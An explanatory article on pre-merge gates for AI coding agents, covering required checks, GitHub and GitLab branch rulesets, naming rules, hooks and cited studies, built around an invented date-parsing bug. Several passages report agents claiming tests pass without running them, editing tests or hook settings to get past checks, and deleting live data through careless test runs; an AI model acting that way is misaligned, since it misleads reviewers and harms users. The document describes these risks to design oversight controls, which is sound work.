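# Pre-merge quality gates for AI-written code: required checks, branch rules and limits on the scope of changes

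## How a code change reaches the main branch

A pre-merge quality gate is a condition that a proposed code change must meet before it joins the code that the whole project shares. Typical conditions are that the changed program still builds, its tests pass, and a second person has read the change. Such gates are much older than AI-written code. Graves, in *Larger Testing*, dates mandatory automated tests on Google's web server to 2003.

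Coding agents now write some of the code that people used to write. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's code, edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little human help. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, a team can set an agent to run automatically on a schedule or whenever somebody reports a bug. When fewer people watch the work, teams depend more on the conditions a change must meet before it reaches the main branch.

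### Repositories, branches and pull requests

A project keeps its code in a repository, which GitHub compares to a project folder that also holds the revision history of every file. Projects usually use Git to keep this history. Each time someone saves a piece of work, Git records a commit, which has an ID, an author and a short message. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* explains that a commit points to a snapshot of the files, not to a list of edits. Comparing two snapshots produces the list of edits, or diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes in each file. Anyone can therefore compute what a change touches instead of relying on its author's description.

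A branch is a chain of commits that grows at one end. The main branch, named "main" in most new repositories, holds the shared code from which the team builds the product and starts new work. Someone who wants to change the program starts a second branch from it, commits there, and pushes the commits, which means sending them from a local copy to the hosted repository. These steps don't change the main branch.

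Merging brings the changes on one branch into another. Git finds what each branch has changed since they split and combines those changes. If both branches changed the same line in different ways, Git stops and someone has to resolve the conflict by hand. If they changed different lines, the merge normally goes through, whether or not the changes make sense together.

A pull request is a proposal to merge (GitLab, a rival platform, calls it a merge request). GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what appears on a pull request's page: the discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, the diff, and a merge box. The merge box shows the author the gates and what still has to happen before the merge can go ahead.

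According to Google's *Testing Overview*, almost no team there uses branches, and every change goes straight into the newest version of one enormous repository. Google's gates, which include a review by at least one other engineer, apply before a change is submitted rather than before a branch is merged.

### From a task to a pull request

The following project is invented, along with its file names and its bug. It is a small web service for booking rooms. Its language is TypeScript, which is JavaScript plus notes on what kind of value each variable holds. Users type dates with the day first. The service hands the text to JavaScript's built-in date parser, which takes the month first, so a booking for 03/04/2026 lands on 4 March instead of 3 April. A user reports this, the report becomes number 142 on the project's list of issues, and the team assigns it to a coding agent. The repository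 contains a rules file for agents:

```
1. Before opening a pull request, run all six checks and report the
   results: install, build, type check, unit tests, integration tests,
   smoke test.
2. Name the branch after the issue. For issue 142: agent/142-fix-date
3. Keep the branch level with main (no commits on main that the
   branch lacks).
4. Make no changes unrelated to the issue.
```

For example, GitHub's own agent, Copilot, works in a temporary environment where it can explore the code, make changes, and run tests and linters (programs that flag suspect or untidy code), according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It combines the text of the issue with other context into a prompt for a language model, whose output guides the work. For issue 142, the agent would search the code for where dates come in, settle on a plan, edit the parser, run the tests, and edit again if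 they fail. Copilot also scans its new code for known kinds of vulnerability and for passwords left in the text, then commits and pushes. Each task gets one branch and one pull request, and a session can last at most 59 minutes.

If someone assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub always creates a pull request. If someone types a prompt instead, the agent works on a branch by default, and the person can look at the diff and ask for changes before a pull request is created. Either way, the agent writes a summary of what it did. Copilot's commits also link to the session log, so a reviewer can check the summary against the steps the agent took.

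Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between February and April 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a matched set that people had written without an agent. Of the merged agent requests, 54.9% were merged without changes. These figures describe models that are now old. The most common reason for revising an agent's pull request before merging was to fix a bug (47.7% of the revised ones). Automated checks are meant to catch more of these bugs without relying on a careful reviewer.

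### The six checks

Each check in rule 1 can catch a fault that the checks before it miss. The botched fixes below belong to the invented project.

The **install check** downloads a project's outside packages from scratch. A JavaScript project lists these packages in package.json and records their exact versions in a lock file. Suppose the agent adds a date library to package.json but doesn't update the lock file. The code still runs in the agent's workspace because the library is already installed there. The command "npm ci", which the JavaScript package manager npm provides for automated environments, removes leftover packages and exits with an error if the two files don't match. The everyday command, "npm install", would hide the mismatch by updating the lock file.

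The **build** step turns the source code into the program that will run. Installing packages doesn't check the project's own code, so a missing bracket in the date parser gets past the install check but makes the build fail.

**Type check.** The build often doesn't check types. Vite, a popular build tool, translates TypeScript into JavaScript without checking types, according to its manual, *Features*. It can translate each file separately, but a type check needs all the files at once and would slow Vite down. The manual recommends running TypeScript's own checker alongside the build.

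TypeScript's *The Basics* gives an example of an error that the type checker finds. In JavaScript, "new Date()" produces a date object, but "Date()" produces a piece of text. A function that expects a date object and receives the text will fail when it runs. The build still succeeds, but the type check reports the mismatch. Even TypeScript's compiler, which does check types, writes its output by default after finding errors, so a built program is no evidence that the types are right. Strictness is also adjustable, and on the loosest settings the checker does not flag values that might be missing, so a pass rules out fewer errors.

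A **unit test** checks the logic of one small piece of code, such as a single function. The original bug swapped the day and month, which passes the type check because both are still valid numbers. A unit test that gives the parser "03/04/2026" and expects 3 April fails on this bug.

An **integration test** checks that a few components work together, such as a server and its database. Unit tests often replace the database with a stand-in written by the test's author. Graves points out that whoever writes the stand-in usually did not write the real component and can be wrong about how it behaves, and that the real component may change later without anybody updating the stand-in. An agent that writes both the fix and its test is in the same position. For example, the corrected service might save a booking's date as "3/4/2026". The unit tests pass because the stand-in accepts any text, but the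 real database requires "2026-04-03" and rejects the booking.

**Smoke test.** Someone, or a script, starts the built program and tries its most basic functions. Suppose the fix reads the order of day and month from a new setting. The tests supply that setting themselves, but nobody has added it to the real service's configuration, so the service crashes on startup. Graves names configuration changes as the number one cause of major outages at Google, including a global one in 2013 that followed an untested network configuration change. CWDS's *Smoke Test*, a glossary entry on a California state website, puts the smoke test before all detailed testing, so that testers do not waste time on a broken program. For that reason, a project can run it straight after the build, where it catches the same faults.

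The later tests cover more of the system, but they are slower, harder to debug and more often flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. As a rough guide, Google aims for a mix of 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% tests of the entire system.

All six checks could pass on a branch that has the wrong name, is three weeks behind main and includes an unrelated redesign of the login page. Rules 2 to 4 in the rules file are there to prevent this. Rule 4, on unrelated changes, is vaguer than it looks. In a sample of merged pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the agents' requests and 12.2% of the human ones. But the most common combinations were a feature, a bug fix or a refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), together with tests for it. Most teams would consider a new test for the date parser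 part of the job, so counting purposes overstates how much of this work was unrelated.

### Three strengths of rule

For example, the invented project has three ways to require that the unit tests pass, and they differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

The first is a written instruction, like the one in the rules file. GitHub calls these custom instructions. They are short statements in ordinary language that the project stores in its repository and Copilot receives as context. Agents often follow them, but an instruction alone can't prevent an agent from skipping the tests.

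The second is a local check, which the agent runs in its own workspace before reporting the result. If the tests fail, the agent can fix the fault before anyone else sees it. The project still depends on the agent to have run the right command on the final version of the code and reported the outcome correctly. Hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in Copilot's work, remove some of that dependence, since the tests no longer run only when the agent starts them.

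The third is a condition that the platform enforces. The project's own servers run the tests on the pushed commits (a remote check), usually through a continuous integration (CI) service, which starts the run automatically on every push. Once an administrator marks the check as required, the platform blocks the merge until the check passes, regardless of what the agent does or writes in its summary. Microsoft's *Examples of implementing PR governance*, a training unit on pull requests from agents, describes this step as turning a "process expectation" into a "system guarantee".

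A required check guarantees only what it tests, which can be very little. Microsoft's unit gives the example of a check called Plan Gate, which is meant to block any pull request that lacks a plan. Its script looks for a template file in the repository but never reads the pull request's description. Once the file is in place, every pull request passes, with or without a plan.

GitHub warns that a rule allowing commits only from certain authors can prevent Copilot from creating or updating pull requests. An administrator can exempt Copilot from the rule, but GitHub then no longer enforces it on Copilot, so for Copilot the rule is at most an instruction.

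Some of the four rules in the invented file are easier to enforce than others. A machine can run tests, compare a branch name with a pattern, count the commits that a branch lacks, and list the files that a change touches. Deciding whether an edit is unrelated to issue 142 takes judgement, so a platform can only enforce a measurable substitute or require a person to decide.

### What a gate can and cannot limit

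A pre-merge gate limits what enters the main branch. Requiring all six checks to pass before a merge keeps out the mismatched lock file, the missing bracket and the swapped month.

Rejecting a pull request doesn't undo what the agent did before the merge. Suppose the agent's workspace holds the password to the live booking database, and the agent runs its integration tests on that database instead of on a test copy. The tests clear the bookings table before they start, as tests often do, and so delete the customers' bookings, even though the diff may be flawless.

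Protection against this has to come from limits on the workspace and on credentials. GitHub gives Copilot access only to the repository where it is working. A firewall, on by default, is meant to stop code and other sensitive data from leaking. The agent receives only the passwords and keys that an administrator has set aside for agents, not those that the project's CI uses. These limits apply while the agent is working, whether or not it opens a pull request, and even a project with excellent merge conditions needs them.

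Remote checks run a change on the project's servers, possibly before anyone has read it. GitHub therefore doesn't run the automated jobs for a Copilot pull request until a person with write access to the repository approves them.

Every change also has to pass the required checks before it reaches main. If an agent could push directly to main, or merge without the checks, every condition on the pull request would be optional. Copilot can push only to a single branch, never directly to main, so its work has to go through a merge. Microsoft's training unit considers this kind of bypass "less a model problem and more a workflow design failure". To prevent it, the project has to decide which branches the agent may write to.

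## Branch names and push rights

On GitHub and GitLab, administrators control who may write to a branch by setting rules that apply to branches by name. Git itself treats "main" and "agent/142-fix-date" alike, but when someone pushes, the hosting platform compares the branch name with the patterns in the project's rules and enforces the rules that match. If all agent branches start with "agent/", one pattern covers them all, including future ones, and the project can set conditions for them that people's branches don't have to meet.

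GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* explains that an asterisk in a branch name pattern matches any run of characters except a slash. So `agent/*` matches `agent/142-fix-date` but not `agent/142/fix-date`, while `agent/**/*` matches both. If the agent creates a branch that the pattern doesn't match, the rules for agent branches don't apply to it.

### Protecting main on GitHub

GitHub has two systems for this, and a project can use both on the same branch. The older one is the branch protection rule. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, such a rule by default prevents anyone from deleting the branch or force-pushing to it. A force push replaces a branch's history instead of adding to it, so it can remove colleagues' work or point the branch at commits that nobody approved.

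Neither ban stops an ordinary push to main. To block those pushes, an administrator has to turn on more settings, such as requiring an approved pull request or listing the users, teams and apps that may push. By default, the rule exempts repository administrators. They can also edit the rules, so an agent's account should never have admin rights.

The newer system is the ruleset, a named list of rules. Several rulesets can apply to a branch at once, but only one branch protection rule can. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, if two rulesets contain different versions of the same rule, the stricter version applies. For example, if one requires two approvals and the other requires three, the branch requires three. Anyone with read access to the repository can view its active rulesets.

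To protect main in the booking project, an administrator would:

1. Create a branch ruleset in the repository's settings and set its status to "Active". A "Disabled" ruleset has no effect.
2. Leave the bypass list empty. This list holds the roles, teams and apps that the ruleset doesn't bind.
3. Choose main as the target.
4. Keep the bans on deletion and force pushes, which GitHub selects by default, and add "Require a pull request before merging".

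If a rule requires pull requests, every change to main has to go through one, but nobody necessarily has to approve it. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists approvals and required checks as further options. GitHub also offers a weaker exemption, "For pull requests only". An account with this exemption can't push directly to main, but it can open a pull request, which leaves a record of the change, and merge it in spite of the rules.

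### Rules about names

Rule 2 in the project's rules file tells the agent to name its branch after the issue. On GitHub's Enterprise plan, an administrator can enforce the format with a rule called "Restrict branch names" and a regular expression, which is a more exact notation for text patterns. This one would fit:

```
^agent/[0-9]+-[a-z0-9-]+\n?$
```

The pattern matches "agent/", a number of any length, a hyphen, and then lower-case letters, digits and hyphens. GitHub recommends the "\n?" near the end because some ways of pushing add a line break to the text the platform checks. An administrator can first set the rule's status to "Evaluate" to test it without blocking anyone.

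Other plans lack this rule. *Restrict GitHub branches to specific prefixes*, a blog post by the consultancy Xebia, describes a workaround that bans the creation of all branches, then exempts the permitted prefixes. The exemptions use the simpler asterisk notation, which can require the prefix and a digit after it but cannot express "a number of any length, then a hyphen".

The platform checks only the form of the name. It accepts agent/999-fix-date even if the project has no issue 999, and agent/142-fix-date even if the branch also redesigns the login page. GitHub recommends naming rules for consistency and warns that they don't replace security measures such as code review.

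### What only permissions can do

A branch name such as agent/142-fix-date suggests that an agent made the branch and identifies the issue to read. The project can also set rules for branches with the agent/ prefix. But people can use the prefix too, and the name on its own doesn't restrict where an agent can push. An agent whose account has write access can push to any branch that no rule closes to it, including main.

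GitHub's rulesets can keep the agent out, in a slightly backward way. A ruleset lists who is exempt, not whom it binds, so to restrict only the agent, the administrator restricts everyone and exempts the human developers. The booking project could use four rulesets:

| Branches | Rule | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | Changes only through pull requests; no deletion or force pushes | Nobody |
| All except `agent/**/*` | No creating these branches or pushing to them | The developers' team |
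| `agent/**/*` | No creating these branches | The agent's account |
| `agent/**/*` | Signed commits only | Nobody |

The second ruleset makes GitHub reject the agent's pushes to main and to other branches without the prefix, such as "fix-date". Developers are exempt from it but still can't push directly to main, because the first ruleset applies to them too. The third ruleset lets only the agent create branches with the prefix, so the prefix reliably shows that the agent created the branch. This ruleset has to stay separate from the rule on signed commits (covered below) because an exemption covers every rule in a ruleset, and combining them would also exempt the agent from signing. Other bots, such as those that update outside packages, would need their own exemptions.

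These rules depend on the agent having its own account. If it runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's credentials, its pushes count as the developer's, and the team's exemption covers them. The release GitLab (2026) announced in November uses both arrangements. Each scheduled agent task runs under a dedicated service account with limited permissions, and the audit record lists the agent's actions separately from people's. When someone sends GitLab's agent a request in Slack, the agent acts with that person's permissions.

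### GitLab's equivalents

GitLab protects a repository's default branch from the start. The most important setting described in GitLab's *Protected branches* is "Allowed to push and merge". If an administrator sets it to "No one" and picks a role under "Allowed to merge", every change has to go through a merge request. The manual is inconsistent about what happens if the setting is left empty. According to one table, nobody can push, but according to a later note, pushing isn't restricted at all. Choosing "No one" explicitly avoids the problem.

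When several rules match a branch, GitLab applies the most permissive one for most settings, while GitHub's rulesets apply the most restrictive. Suppose a project bans all pushes to main, and someone later adds a rule for `m*` that lets developers push. Developers could then push to main on GitLab, but the ban would hold on GitHub. A team that moves between the platforms therefore can't safely copy its rules across.

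On the Premium and Ultimate plans, GitLab can check branch names against a regular expression (*Push rules*). The default branch always passes this check. GitLab also prohibits names of 40 hexadecimal characters, which look like commit IDs.

### How GitHub confines Copilot

Copilot cloud agent has built-in limits that apply even if a project has no rules of its own. Only someone with write access to the repository can start it. It can push to only one branch, and for a new task GitHub gives that branch a name starting with "copilot/". It can't run "git push" or other Git commands itself, and its credentials allow only simple pushes. The project's own branch rules also apply. Copilot cloud agent can't merge a pull request, but the separate Copilot desktop app can complete a merge if the developer allows it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI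 coding agents* (2026).

The rest of the branch name describes the task. Copilot's branches used to have random strings for names, but GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* gives "copilot/add-theme-switcher" as an example of the newer style. For issue 142, the name might be "copilot/fix-date-parsing". That name breaks rule 2 of the booking project, and the second ruleset in the table would block the branch. A project that uses Copilot would do best to replace "agent/" with "copilot/" in its rules and stop requiring an issue number. It could instead exempt Copilot from the second ruleset, but that would also lift the ban on pushing to other branches, and only Copilot's built-in limits would then prevent those pushes.

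If someone mentions @copilot on an existing pull request, Copilot gets write access to that pull request's branch, even if the branch name doesn't start with "copilot/". This is convenient when a developer wants help with half-finished work, but it means that a search for "copilot/" won't find everything Copilot has written. It can also expose a release branch. If someone mentions @copilot on a pull request to merge the release branch back into main, Copilot can write to the release branch unless that branch has its own protection.

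Commits are a more complete record than branch names. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). When Copilot runs on a schedule rather than at someone's request, GitHub attributes the work to the person who set up the automation.

An author's name on a commit is weak evidence of who wrote it, since Git lets anyone put any name in that field. GitLab warns that even its rule comparing author names with account names doesn't prevent impersonation, and recommends signatures instead. A signature is a code that the signer computes from the commit with a secret key. If anyone alters the commit, the signature no longer matches. Copilot signs all its commits, and GitHub labels them "Verified". The label is evidence of where a commit came from, but it doesn't show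 that the code works.

Copilot couldn't always sign its commits. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) lists signing as an example of a rule the agent can't follow, so a team that required signatures had to exempt Copilot to use it. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (April 2026) announced that the agent now signs them, so the exemption is no longer needed. A team that added one for this reason should delete it, because it also frees Copilot from every other rule in the same ruleset.

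### Names and targets in GitHub Agentic Workflows

With GitHub Agentic Workflows, a team describes a recurring task in plain English, and a coding agent carries it out on GitHub's automation service. The tool became generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The agent has read-only access to the repository by default. It commits in its own workspace, and a separate job with write permission copies the changes to a new branch, signs the commits, pushes them and opens the pull request. This job also enforces limits on the files and the size of the change.

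The agent therefore only suggests a branch name. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that the job replaces invalid characters and adds a random suffix, so agent/142-fix-date might become agent/142-fix-date-cde2a954. The regular expression above would accept this name, since the suffix contains only lower-case letters and digits, but a script that looks for the exact name the agent suggested would miss the branch.

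The `preserve-branch-name` setting turns the suffix off. The branch then has exactly the name in the project's rules file, but a second attempt at issue 142 conflicts with the branch from the first. By default, the job opens an issue instead of a pull request when this happens. The `recreate-ref` setting makes it delete the old branch and create a new one, which suits a branch whose earlier pull request has already been merged. Recreating the branch also removes any unmerged commits a reviewer added to it.

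The team also controls which branch the pull request targets:

```
create-pull-request:
  base-branch: main
  allowed-base-branches:
    - main
    - release/*
```

The first setting defines the default target branch. The list below it lets the agent choose another branch during a run if its name matches one of the patterns. With these settings, the agent could propose the date fix for release/2.1 but not for staging. Without the list, the job uses main whatever the agent requests. With Copilot, the person who assigns the task can choose the target, an option that GitHub's *Agents page* (2025) introduced.

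The choice matters because merge conditions depend on the target branch. A change aimed at release/2.1 instead of main has to satisfy only the rules that match release/2.1, and there may be none, so every branch on the list needs its own protection. The booking project releases from main, so it can leave the list out.

Workflows can also push to existing pull requests. By default, a workflow can push only to the pull request that triggered the run, but a team can allow it to push to any pull request in the repository. In that case, GitHub recommends requiring a title prefix or a label, and the tool warns teams that set neither.

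The separation between the agent and the job that pushes depends on configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows in which a team grants write permissions directly or adds custom jobs. Before updating a pull request, the job checks whether the branch is protected, but if it lacks permission to look up the rules, it logs a warning and pushes anyway. GitHub still enforces the rules when it receives the push, so the ruleset on main is what stops such a workflow from pushing there.

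## Checks the agent runs before it pushes

If the type check fails in the agent's own workspace, the agent gets the error message within seconds and can fix the fault while it is still working on the task. The same fault in a pull request would use up a run on the project's servers and possibly a reviewer's time.

### The loop on issue 142

The agent runs each check as a command. A command ends with an exit code, which is 0 for success and another number for failure, and it usually prints what went wrong. The agent reads this output, edits the code and tries again. The booking project uses these commands:

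```
npm ci                     # install what the lock file lists
npm run build
npx tsc --noEmit           # type check only, writes no files
npm run test:unit
npm run test:integration
npm run smoke
```

It helps if the agent runs the tests once before editing anything. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, starts each session on an existing project this way, because the agent then knows that tests exist and has to work out how to run them. The first run also shows which tests were already failing, so the agent doesn't later try to repair something it didn't break.

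The session might then go like this:

1. The agent rewrites the date parser with a new date library. `npm ci` fails because the lock file doesn't list the library. The agent runs `npm install` to update the lock file, and `npm ci` now succeeds.
2. The build succeeds.
3. The type check reports that the booking form still passes text to a function that now expects a date object. The agent changes the form.
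4. A unit test fails because the parser still reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March. The agent had given the library the wrong date format, and corrects it.
5. The integration tests fail because the database rejects "3/4/2026". The agent converts the date before saving it.
6. The smoke test passes.

The agent isn't finished, because it changed the code in step 5, after the type check and unit tests had passed. The new conversion could make either of them fail. The agent has to go back to the build and continue until every check passes on the same version. Otherwise it can truthfully report six passes even though no single version passed all six checks.

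### Which check to run first

Suppose the type check takes 10 seconds and fails on 20% of attempts, the unit tests take 30 seconds and fail on 25%, and the integration tests take 300 seconds and fail on 15%. (These numbers are invented.) The agent stops at the first failure. If it starts with the quickest check, the unit tests run on only 80% of attempts and the integration tests on 60%, so the average attempt takes

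10 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 300 = 214 seconds.

In the opposite order, it takes

300 + 0.85 × 30 + 0.85 × 0.75 × 10 ≈ 332 seconds.

The better order saves about two minutes per attempt on average, all of it on attempts that fail, because an attempt that passes every check takes 340 seconds in either order.

The failure rate matters as well as the speed. Running check A before check B takes t<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)t<sub>B</sub> on average, where t is a check's duration and p is its failure rate. This is shorter than the reverse order if t<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>A</sub> is smaller than t<sub>B</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>, so the check with the smaller ratio should go first. A smoke test that takes 20 seconds but fails only 2% of the time has a ratio of 1,000, compared with 120 for the unit tests and 2,000 for the integration tests. It should therefore run after the unit tests, even though it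 is quicker, and before the integration tests. The rule assumes that failures are independent and that the checks can run in any order. In practice, the install has to come first, and the smoke test needs a build.

If the full test suite is very slow, the agent can run only the tests its change might affect. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested this on 100 real issues from open-source Python projects, using a small open model on consumer hardware. Its tool analyses a repository and writes a text file listing the relevant tests for each source file. Without any help, the agent's patches broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed before. When the researchers told the agent to write tests before code but didn't give it the list, this rose to 9.94%. When they gave it the list as well, it fell to 1.82%.

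The agent with the list broke 407 fewer tests than the agent without help, but 390 of these came from two tasks. In one, which accounts for 310, the agent without help had broken all 322 tests. In the other, which accounts for 80, the agent with the list produced no patch. The share of patches that broke at least one test hardly changed (30.2% without help, 33.3% with the list). The list may therefore prevent an occasional patch that breaks many tests, but these results give little sign that it makes the typical patch safer.

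### A line in a rules file

The simplest way to get an agent to run checks is to put the instruction in a rules file, as the booking project does. Over 60,000 open-source projects use a common format for these files called AGENTS.md, according to the format's website. The format has no required sections. The site's sample file lists commands for installing, linting and testing, and includes an instruction to fix errors "until the whole suite is green". In a large repository, each package can have its own file, and the one nearest to the edited code takes precedence. Instructions the user types in the chat override all of these files.

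*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of agent instruction files, found that 49.7% of the repositories had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. This was the most common specific subject for a rule, narrowly ahead of writing tests (48.2%).

Two controlled experiments compared agents with and without rules files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. The tests included 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no rules file, so each agent's own software generated one. Another 138 tasks came from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written one.

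The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. If a file mentioned uv, a Python package tool, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. All the models ran more tests when they had a file. But the success rate rose by only 2.4% on average with files written by developers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and it fell slightly with generated files. The cost per task rose by 20% to 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with developers' files.

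The checks may still be useful. The researchers counted a task as solved if the final code passed a set of tests, so a rule that keeps a mismatched lock file or an untidy import out of a pull request would barely affect the score. The experiment also shows little about builds, because Python has no separate compile step.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The tasks came from merged pull requests in three Python projects, 15 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions, which produced 288 usable runs. Hidden tests decided whether a run succeeded:

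| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No rules file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file in its prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files to look up when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

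The near misses are more informative than the averages. One task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug in it. A list of commands or style rules would not have prevented either mistake.

Khatri's results also suggest that a rules file can reduce testing. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per session. This fell to 2.44 with the whole file in the prompt and to 1.67 with topic files, while the average session shortened from about 45 minutes to 34. These results come from only a handful of tasks, and Codex's sessions didn't get shorter. Still, they fit with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents adjust their testing to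 the instructions in the file, while the outcome stays about the same.

Compliance looks less consistent outside experiments. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from rules files against agents' commits. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the rest in only some. So if an agent ignores a rule once, it will probably keep ignoring it, and a team can check a few commits to see which rules work. Average compliance was lowest for instructions about the development process, at 34.0%, but this gap disappeared when the researchers kept only the instructions with more commits to judge by. Commits don't show most of the commands an agent ran beforehand, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often agents obey "run the tests".

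The length of the rules file may be part of the problem. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that important rules get lost in a long file, and recommends deleting every line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes. The booking project's file could contain little more than the six commands, in order.

### Hooks that run the checks automatically

The harness, the program that runs the model's commands and passes back the results, also starts the hooks, so a hook doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Anthropic calls rules files "advisory" and hooks "deterministic". *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment with ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt.

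Claude Code can run a hook after each action, so a project can format or type-check the code every time the agent edits a file. The hook can't undo the edit, and if it is set to run only after the editing tools, it won't run when the agent changes files through shell commands.

A Stop hook runs when the agent finishes responding and can send it back to work. The booking project could use this script:

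```
#!/bin/bash
if npx tsc --noEmit >&2 && npm run test:unit >&2; then
  exit 0
fi
echo "Type check or unit tests failed. Fix them first." >&2
exit 2
```

The exit code in the last line determines whether the agent can finish. According to Anthropic's hooks guide, code 2 blocks the agent from finishing and returns the error output to it, but with most other codes the action goes ahead. Test runners usually exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a team that used `npm run test:unit` directly as the hook would see an error notice, but the agent could still finish.

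The script leaves out the integration tests because they take five minutes and a Stop hook runs every time Claude Code finishes a response, even if it has only answered a question.

Claude Code overrides even this hook after eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between. A tool call is an action such as editing a file or running a command, so the cap stops an agent that just keeps replying but not one that is still trying repairs. The guide suggests avoiding the cap by having the script let the agent finish if the script has already sent it back. A team that copies this pattern forces only one more attempt, after which the agent can stop with its tests still failing.

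A hook can also use a model to make the decision. Anthropic gives the example of a second agent that runs the test suite and judges whether the first may finish, but it describes these hooks as experimental and recommends ordinary commands for production work. There is little reason to add a model's judgement to a check that has a clear exit code. A model makes more sense for a question that no command can answer, such as "are all the requested tasks complete?"

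Where the hook is stored affects how easily the agent can get around it. If it is in a settings file in the repository, the agent may be able to edit it. Claude Code also lets an organisation set hooks centrally. According to GitHub's *Customize agent workflows with hooks*, the hook file for Copilot's cloud agent must be on the repository's default branch, so a new hook has no effect until somebody merges it.

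### Why a local pass is only a report

When an agent writes "all tests pass" in its summary, it is making a claim about what happened in its workspace, and that claim is sometimes false. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which some agents wrote those words without having run a matching check.

Anthropic recommends telling the agent to run the tests "and show the output" before it reports a task complete. The output is better evidence than the agent's claim that the tests passed, and reading it takes a reviewer less time than rerunning them. But the agent chooses what to paste into its summary, so the session log is a better place to check the output.

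A genuine pass can also be misleading, because the workspace may differ from the project's servers. Suppose the agent's fix stores "2026-04-03" and reads it back with JavaScript's date parser, which treats that text as midnight in Universal Time. The workspace uses Universal Time, so the test gets 3 April and passes. The project's servers use New York time, where that moment falls on the evening of 2 April, so the same test fails.

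Differences in network access and credentials can make correct code fail the agent's checks. GitHub runs Copilot's hooks in a sandbox that by default can reach only GitHub's and Copilot's own addresses and lacks the access token that GitHub's automated jobs normally use. An integration test that contacts an outside email service would fail there, and the agent might waste time trying to fix code that works. The team should either allow that service through the firewall or run the test only on the project's servers.

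The checks can change while the agent works. GitLab's *Agentic coding is only as good as its context* (2026) gives the example of a pipeline that fails because the agent didn't know about a recently added linter rule. An agent that started from an older copy of the main branch can pass every check in its workspace and still break rules added since then.

The agent can also change the tests, or write new ones based on its misunderstanding of the task. Anthropic suggests committing a test that reproduces the bug before the agent starts, then using a hook to block edits to test files during the fix. For issue 142, a developer would commit the test that expects 3 April. If that test then passes, it is stronger evidence that the bug is fixed than a passing test the agent wrote afterwards.

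### Stripe's limit of two CI rounds

The payments company Stripe says it combines quick local checks with slower remote ones. Its in-house agents, called minions, work without supervision, usually from a request in the chat program Slack. Stripe's *Minions* reported that the company merged over a thousand pull requests a week that minions had written entirely and humans had reviewed. By March 2026 the figure was over 1,300, according to InfoQ (2026).

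Each minion follows what Stripe calls a blueprint, a workflow that mixes model-driven steps with ordinary code. The model decides what to do in the steps "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures". The steps "Run configured linters" and "Push changes" are ordinary code, so a minion can't skip the linters.

The sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The minion edits the code on an isolated machine with no access to real user data or production services.
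2. The blueprint runs a selection of linters and repeats this step until the branch is ready to push. The automatic lint run on each push takes less than five seconds.
3. The minion pushes the branch, and CI runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million.
4. Some failing tests come with an automatic fix, which the system applies. The minion gets the remaining failures and one chance to repair them.
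5. The minion pushes again for a second CI run. If tests still fail, the branch goes back to the person who requested the work.

Stripe's local checks are lighter than the booking project's six. Stripe has over three million tests and considers it infeasible to run them all locally, so it runs only the quickest checks before the push and leaves the rest to CI. The booking project's tests take less than six minutes, so its agent can reasonably run everything before pushing.

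Copilot limits the length of each session instead of the number of rounds, and Khatri stopped Claude Code at $6 per run. An advantage of limiting rounds is that a person gets the branch at a predictable point, with a list of the tests that still fail. Stripe considers a minion's partly correct work an excellent starting point for an engineer.

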